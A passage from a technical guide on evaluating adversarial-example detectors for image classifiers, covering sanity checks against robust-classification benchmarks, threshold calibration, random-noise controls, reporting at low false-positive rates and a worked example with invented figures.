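| 4/255 | at least 96% | 85% |
| 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |
| 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| 26/255 | at least 80% | 44% |

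The classifiers perform steadily worse as the perturbation budget grows, while the detectors still perform as claimed even at 26/255. Most of the surveyed studies used only attacks that were not designed to evade the detector, which would explain the detectors' results.

The right-hand column needs updating. The best CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 include 75.3% from *MeanSparse* (2024) and 76.6% from *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), which tested a randomised model with a version of AutoAttack for such models. The check needs a figure at 4/255, but CIFAR-10 studies usually test at 8/255. The *MeanSparse* classifier labels 93.6% of clean images correctly, so its accuracy at 4/255 must lie between 75.3% and 93.6%. If its accuracy falls faster as the budget grows, as in the table above, it should be about 85% or slightly more at 4/255.

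A claim of 90% robust detection accuracy at 8/255 would therefore still probably imply a record in classification. The result for the verifier in *Learning to Verify* is not suspect in this way, because subtracting its 57% of accepted attacks, 6% of false alarms and 7% of clean errors from 100% leaves only about 30%.

*A Few Large Shifts* makes a stronger claim. With a classifier trained to resist attacks, its detector had a "system" robust accuracy of at least 93% at 8/255 under a detector-aware attack. This measure leaves out false alarms and images that the classifier gets wrong before any attack, so the result may not exceed 85% once these are counted. Subtracting the 7% of attacks that succeed and the 5% of false alarms leaves 88%. If the classifier also mislabels one clean image in ten, 78% remains. That would not be a record, but it would still be impressive for a ResNet-110, which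 is far smaller than the network behind the 75.3% result.

Perfect detection can also result from a high rate of false alarms. On MNIST, Zhang and colleagues' detectors caught every attack at an L2 budget of 3.0 but also flagged about 80% of clean digits. The detectors' robust detection accuracy is therefore at most about 20%, so the result doesn't imply a remarkable classifier.

RobustBench already uses 4/255 for ImageNet, so the comparison needs no estimate. *MeanSparse* reports 62.1% robust accuracy at that budget, so anyone who claims more than 62.1% for robust detection at 8/255 is implicitly claiming a better classifier. Zhou and Patel's detector caught 91.6% of BIM attacks on ImageNet at 16/255, with 1.4% false alarms. This result is best read as evidence about BIM alone. If the classifier mislabels a quarter of clean images, treating the result as protection against every attack would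 imply 65% robust classification at 8/255, which is higher than the 62.1% that *MeanSparse* reports at half that budget.

### What the check can miss

A claim can pass the check and still be wrong. A stronger attack might reduce the verifier's 30% to zero, and the theorem doesn't show whether one would. The check also needs error rates at a stated threshold, so it doesn't work for a study that reports only an AUROC.

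Both halves of the comparison must use the same dataset and distance measure, and the distances must add up as they do in the proof. L∞ and L2 distances do, but the usual measure of an adversarial patch, the number of adjoining pixels it covers, does not.

The benchmark itself can be too high, in which case more of the doubtful detection claims pass. For example, an attack designed for *MeanSparse* slightly lowered its robust accuracy.

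The largest gap is the computation required. For a CIFAR-10 image and a detector budget of 8/255, the search covers 9 possible levels for each of 3,072 values, or about 10²⁹³¹ images. No computer could check them all, and a faster search might miss the images the detector accepts. So a good detector doesn't provide a usable classifier. If unlimited computation made robust classification much easier, a claim that a detector beats the best practical classifiers need not be suspicious.

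Tramèr doubts that computation is the obstacle to robust classification, since existing classifiers can already reach 100% robust accuracy on their CIFAR-10 training images. They fail on new images, which suggests a shortage of data, and the theorem's classifier needs no more training data than the detector did. Results for certified systems, whose robustness is mathematically proven, also fit the factor of two between the perturbation budgets for detection and classification. One certified classifier reached 39% on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, and an efficient certified detector reached 37% at 8/255.

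Extra computation can help in principle. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) proved in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* that, under cryptographic assumptions, there are tasks for which a defence that does extra work after seeing the input can withstand attacks that defeat every fixed model trained with the same resources. They constructed these tasks for the proof, and the tasks involve generating one of many valid answers. The attacks also have no perturbation budget, so the result doesn't establish whether more computation would make image classifiers more robust.

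## Reporting a result and checking a published one

The budget, the test images and the attacks all affect how well a detector appears to work, so a researcher should settle them before seeing any scores. The test then runs in this order:

1. Choose the source images, budgets, attacks and detector settings, and write them down.
2. Set the detection threshold on clean images that have no other role in the study.
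3. Run every attack on every source image at every budget, and keep the attacks that fail.
4. Add random noise of the same size to the same source images.
5. For each attack and budget, report the detection rate at a low false positive rate beside the AUROC.

### Settling the choices first

Someone who has already seen the scores can easily find a reason to drop a photograph that lowers them or to adjust a setting. *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (2025) re-examined AmI, a detector that flags an image when its own prediction differs from the classifier's. AmI missed three Carlini-Wagner images at the default value of one setting. When the researchers changed the value to 5, it caught all three, raising its detection rate to 100%. They concluded that AmI's outstanding results came from tuning this setting.

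Three images change a detection rate only slightly, but that is enough to turn a nearly perfect result into a perfect one. Researchers who need to tune a detector should use images, and preferably attacks, that are not in the test set.

### Setting the threshold

*A Few Large Shifts* sets the threshold by sorting the scores of n clean images from lowest to highest. For a target false positive rate of α, the threshold is score number (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The detector flags only images that score above it. With 1,000 images and a target of 1%, the threshold is the 991st score.

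A new clean image is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the combined ranking, and 10 of those places are above the threshold, so its chance of causing a false alarm is just under 1%. This holds only if new clean images are of the same kind as the calibration images and the researcher fixed the detector before scoring the calibration images.

For CIFAR-10, the paper used 40,000 clean images to train the detector's networks and another 5,000 to put the detector's two scores on a common scale. It then set the threshold on 5,000 more and measured false alarms on a final 5,000. The target false-alarm rate was 5%, and the measured rate was 5.6%. With 100 calibration images, the average rate was about 5%, but one draw in twenty gave a rate above 8.3%. With 2,500 images, one draw in twenty gave a rate above 5.8%.

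*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* shows calibration both working and failing for its detector, SAEgis. The paper set the threshold for 2% false alarms on 100 clean images, so the threshold depended on the two or three highest scores. The single-layer version then flagged between one and three of 100 new clean images from the same collection, as intended.

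When the developers calibrated that version on everyday pictures and tested it on medical ones, it flagged about 41% of clean images in one test. Clean medical images activated more of the features that SAEgis associates with attacks, so the threshold was too low for them.

*A Few Large Shifts* measured the same problem with five harmless alterations, using a threshold meant to flag 5% of clean images.

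| Alteration | False positive rate, original threshold | False positive rate, new threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 5.2% | 5.4% |
| Contrast | 4.7% | 4.5% |
| Blur | 6.5% | 5.0% |
| Random noise | 35.0% | 5.2% |
| Pixelation | 78.8% | 4.9% |

Resetting the threshold on altered images brought the false alarms back to normal. But raising a threshold also makes a detector miss more attacks, so a researcher who resets the threshold should measure the detection rate again.

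### What a modest design costs

A design with 300 source images, five budgets and three attacks produces 4,500 attacked images. The budgets could run from 1/255 to 16/255, doubling each time. FGSM, standard PGD and PGD with a loss that favours uncertain predictions would be a reasonable set of attacks, because they leave different traces.

A minimum-norm attack such as DeepFool has no budget to vary, so it adds only 300 images. To fit its results into the same design, the researcher can count any change above a stated size as a failed attack, as *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* suggests. Random noise at five budgets adds 1,500 images. Including the 300 originals and 1,000 calibration images, the detector has to score 7,600 images. To support a claim about security, the researcher also needs to run a detector-aware attack, which adds another 1,500 images.

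This takes little computing time. In *RAID*, an attack on seven detectors at once took eight hours on one A100 graphics processor. Even if that time covered only one budget (24,000 images), each image took 1.2 seconds, so 4,500 would take an hour and a half. That attack ran 10 steps on seven networks, so it needed 70 gradient calculations per image, more than a 50-step PGD attack on one classifier needs.

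Repeating the attack at one budget with more steps is also worthwhile. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* recommends plotting attack success against the number of steps as well as against the budget. In *RAID*, going from 10 steps to 30 changed the effect of the chosen attacks by at most 4.6 percentage points, so 10 steps were good enough.

For every image, the researcher should record in one file the source, attack, budget, detection score, actual L∞ and L2 sizes of the perturbation, and whether the classifier misclassified it. The researcher can use that file to calculate every figure in this section and to apply the joint detection rule for an opponent who picks the best attack for each image. With 300 images, a detection rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points.

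### Random noise as a control

A detector may respond to any fine disturbance, whether or not it fools the classifier. A researcher can test for this by adding random noise to the clean images and checking whether the detector flags them.

*Detecting Adversaries, yet Faltering to Noise?* (Kalaria, Hazra and Chakrabarti, 2021) reports this test on four detectors that use a generative network to redraw handwritten digits. The table gives the AUROC for separating noisy or attacked images from clean ones, so the ideal result is 0.5 for noise and 1 for attacks.

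| Detector | Random noise | FGSM, L∞ limit | FGSM, L2 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MagNet | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| PuVAE | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Defense-GAN | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Their own | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

PuVAE scored harmless noise as more suspicious than FGSM under an L2 limit, although the two changes were about the same size (L2 norms of roughly 1.6 for the noise and 1.5 for the attack). Without the noise column, its result of 0.96 against ordinary FGSM would look excellent. PuVAE was designed to clean images rather than detect attacks, so this is a reason for caution about using reconstruction error as a detection score, not evidence that PuVAE cleans images poorly.

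Kalaria and colleagues' detector avoids the problem by giving its network both the image and the classifier's label. If an attack changes a cat's label to "dog", the network reconstructs the cat as a dog, and the reconstruction error is large. Random noise rarely changes the label, so the network still reconstructs the cat as a cat.

*RAID* used noise for a different purpose, because its attacks aim to fool detectors of AI-generated images directly. The noise degraded detection far less than PGD did, which shows that the detectors failed because of the attack's direction, not because the images had become grainy. In a study of adversarial detectors, the equivalent check is whether the noise fools the classifier. If it does so as often as the attack, the attack is too weak to test the detector.

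Noise of "the same size" as an attack may match its L∞ norm but have a smaller L2 norm. FGSM moves nearly every value by the full ε. *RAID* drew noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation ε and clipped it to ±ε, which gives an L2 norm about 72% as large as FGSM's. Kalaria and colleagues drew noise uniformly between −ε and ε, which gives about 58%. Moving each value up or down by exactly ε at random matches FGSM in both norms. For PGD, the researcher can take the attack's change to each image and randomly flip the sign of each value, which keeps the size of every change but destroys the pattern that fools the classifier.

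The noise also must not change the classifier's label for an image. *Training Ensembles to Detect Adversarial Examples* (2017) reported false alarms on noisy images alongside results for clean and attacked ones, but limited the noise because stronger noise made the classifier mislabel many CIFAR-10 images. *A Few Large Shifts* kept only noisy images whose label had not changed. With a threshold set for 1% false alarms, its detector flagged about 1% of images with noise of 8/255 and 12% at 32/255.

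A stricter version of the control replaces the clean images with noisy ones. For handwritten digits, *When Not to Classify* (2017) matched the noise to the mean and variance of FGSM's changes, then tested whether its detector could separate attacked digits from noisy ones. It skipped this step for CIFAR-10 on the grounds that colour photographs are already noisy. But that is a reason to expect more false alarms on photographs, so the control matters at least as much there.

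### Detection at a low false positive rate

A detector can have an AUROC close to 1 and still miss many attacks at any threshold with an acceptable false positive rate. The detector in *A Few Large Shifts* caught 95% of FGSM attacks at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 at a false positive rate of 10%, 87% at 5% and 58% at 1%. Joining the published points into an ROC curve gives an AUROC of about 0.97. *Attacking the Trusted Imagination* (2026), which attacks models that predict video frames for robots, reports an AUROC of 0.89 at its smallest budget, but a detection rate of 62% at a false positive rate of 5%.

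The false positive rate matters because attacks are usually rare. If 10 of 1,000 images are attacked, the FGSM results above imply about 9 correct alarms and 50 false ones at a 5% false positive rate, compared with about 6 correct and 10 false at 1%. Ben Hmida and Khan report detection at 1% false positives for this reason.

Some detectors judge a batch of images together. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares a batch of incoming images with a reference set of clean ones, so a 5% false alarm rate means that one clean batch in twenty is flagged. With only ten images per batch, the method detected nearly every attack at 4/255. This rate can't be compared with a detection rate for single images, because ten images supply more evidence and the alarm doesn't show which of them an attacker altered. Zhou and colleagues also point out that a harmless shift in the incoming images can set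 off the alarm, so batch detectors need the noise control too.

Readers can check an AUROC if the paper also reports detection rates at several false positive rates. Against AutoAttack at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the detector in *A Few Large Shifts* caught 93.9% of attacks at a false positive rate of 50%. The other 6.1% of attacked images scored below at least half of the clean ones, which limits the AUROC to about 0.97. The paper's main comparison reports an AUROC of 0.9999 for the same attack, budget, dataset and classifier. The two results must come from different versions of the detector or the attack, so combining them would be misleading.

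Results for a detector with a mathematical guarantee should also include the share of attacks that the detector catches and the guarantee covers. In Zhang and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10 with VGG16, the detectors caught every attack, but the guarantee covered only 62% to 82% of them.

### Reporting a gain over another detector

Which of two detectors performs better can depend on the perturbation budget, so a paper that claims an improvement should plot both detectors' detection rates against the budget, with their thresholds set to the same false positive rate.

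Each point on the curve needs a confidence interval. The researcher can bootstrap the source images as for a single detector, but calculate both detectors' results on each draw and record the difference. A hard photograph tends to lower both results, so using the same images for both detectors cancels much of that variation in the difference. Separate intervals for the two detectors can overlap even when one is reliably better.

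An interval for the gain in AUROC doesn't show how many attacked images benefit, but the differences on individual images do. A detector's AUROC is the share of clean images that score lower than an attacked image, averaged over all attacked images. The gain in AUROC between two detectors is therefore the average difference in these shares. An image benefits if its difference is positive, and if the difference is negative, the detector with the higher AUROC does worse on that image.

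In this invented example, a new detector raises the AUROC from 0.86 to 0.89 on 300 attacked images.

| Source images | Number | Old detector | New detector | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight scenes | 285 | 90% | 89% | −1 |
| Night scenes | 15 | 15% | 95% | +80 |
| All | 300 | 86.3% | 89.3% | +3 |

The new detector is worse on 95% of the images, and the whole gain comes from 15 night scenes. A reader can't tell this from the interval. If every image in a group had the difference shown, the interval would run from about 1 to 5 points, which excludes zero.

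A good test of such a gain is to remove the images that help the new detector most. Here, dropping 12 night scenes, or 4% of the images, leaves the new detector worse on average, while dropping 12 images at random would almost never do so. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) found the same contrast in a ranking of chatbots by people's votes. Removing a carefully chosen 0.00348% of the votes changed the leader, but the leader kept its place in 77 of 100 trials that removed 1% at random.

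A gain that comes from a few images can still be valuable. An attacker who knew about the old detector's weakness would choose night scenes, and the new detector would stop most of those attacks. The new detector fixes a failure on night scenes but does slightly worse on other images. Stating this is more accurate and more useful to readers than reporting an average gain of 3 points.

### A worked check

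In this invented example, a paper claims that its new score separates clean from attacked images better than a baseline does. The separation is 3.2 for the new score and 1.1 for the baseline, measured on one photograph attacked with PGD at a perturbation budget of 8/255. The answers below are also invented.

**What are the units?** The two numbers turn out to be paired differences, each in its own detector's units. Multiplying the new score by ten would change 3.2 to 32 without improving detection at all, so the two numbers can't be compared. The claim that remains is that both scores rose on this photograph. (If the paper had called the numbers d′, the question would be where the standard deviation came from, since one clean photograph can't supply it.)

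**How much do clean scores vary?** The researchers score 300 clean photographs and find standard deviations of 1.6 for the new score and 1.0 for the baseline. The attack therefore moved the new score by 2.0 standard deviations and the baseline by 1.1. The new score still shifted more, but by a factor of less than two instead of nearly three. If the standard deviations had been 4.0 and 0.5, the shifts would have been 0.8 and 2.2, and the baseline would have shifted more. The result supports only the claim that the attack moved the new score further than the baseline on this photograph, relative to each score's normal variation.

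When the budget drops to 2/255, the new score's shift falls from 2.0 to about 0.13, because the score adds up squared differences between neighbouring pixels and its shift therefore scales with the square of the budget. The baseline's shift is proportional to the budget, so it falls from 1.1 to about 0.28, which puts the baseline ahead. Lorenz and colleagues' budget sweep showed that a large decline at 2/255 is not unusual. The claim must mention the budget, because the new score has the advantage only above about 4.4/255.

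On 300 photographs attacked at 8/255, the new score has an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.80 for the baseline. The interval for the gain runs from 0.01 to 0.07, and the baseline does better on 38% of the images. The new score therefore has a small average advantage at 8/255 on this collection, and the original photograph was unusually favourable to it.

Against DeepFool, a minimum-norm attack, the AUROC is 0.53 for the new score and 0.60 for the baseline, as the result at 2/255 suggested. The new score therefore has an advantage only against attacks that use a large budget. Researchers have to test against a minimum-norm attack because the result is hard to predict. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* examined a detector that caught 99% of simple attacks but only 81% of stronger ones, with 28% false alarms. On CIFAR-10, however, Kalaria and colleagues' detector did better against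 Carlini-Wagner attacks (AUROC 0.86) than against PGD at 8/255 (0.78).

Random noise of the same size as the attack, 8/255, leaves the classifier's labels unchanged, yet the new score separates noisy images from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.83, almost the same as for attacked images. The baseline's AUROC for noise is 0.52. The new score therefore detects strong, fine noise whatever its cause, and the claim that it detects attacks as such does not hold. It could still help where clean images never contain such noise, but it would cause many false alarms on grainy photographs.

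The original experiment included none of these tests, but it would have supported a weaker statement: "On one photograph, a PGD attack at 8/255 raised the new score by 3.2 and the baseline score by 1.1. The two scores have different units, and we have not measured how either varies among clean photographs, so these increases do not show which score detects attacks better."
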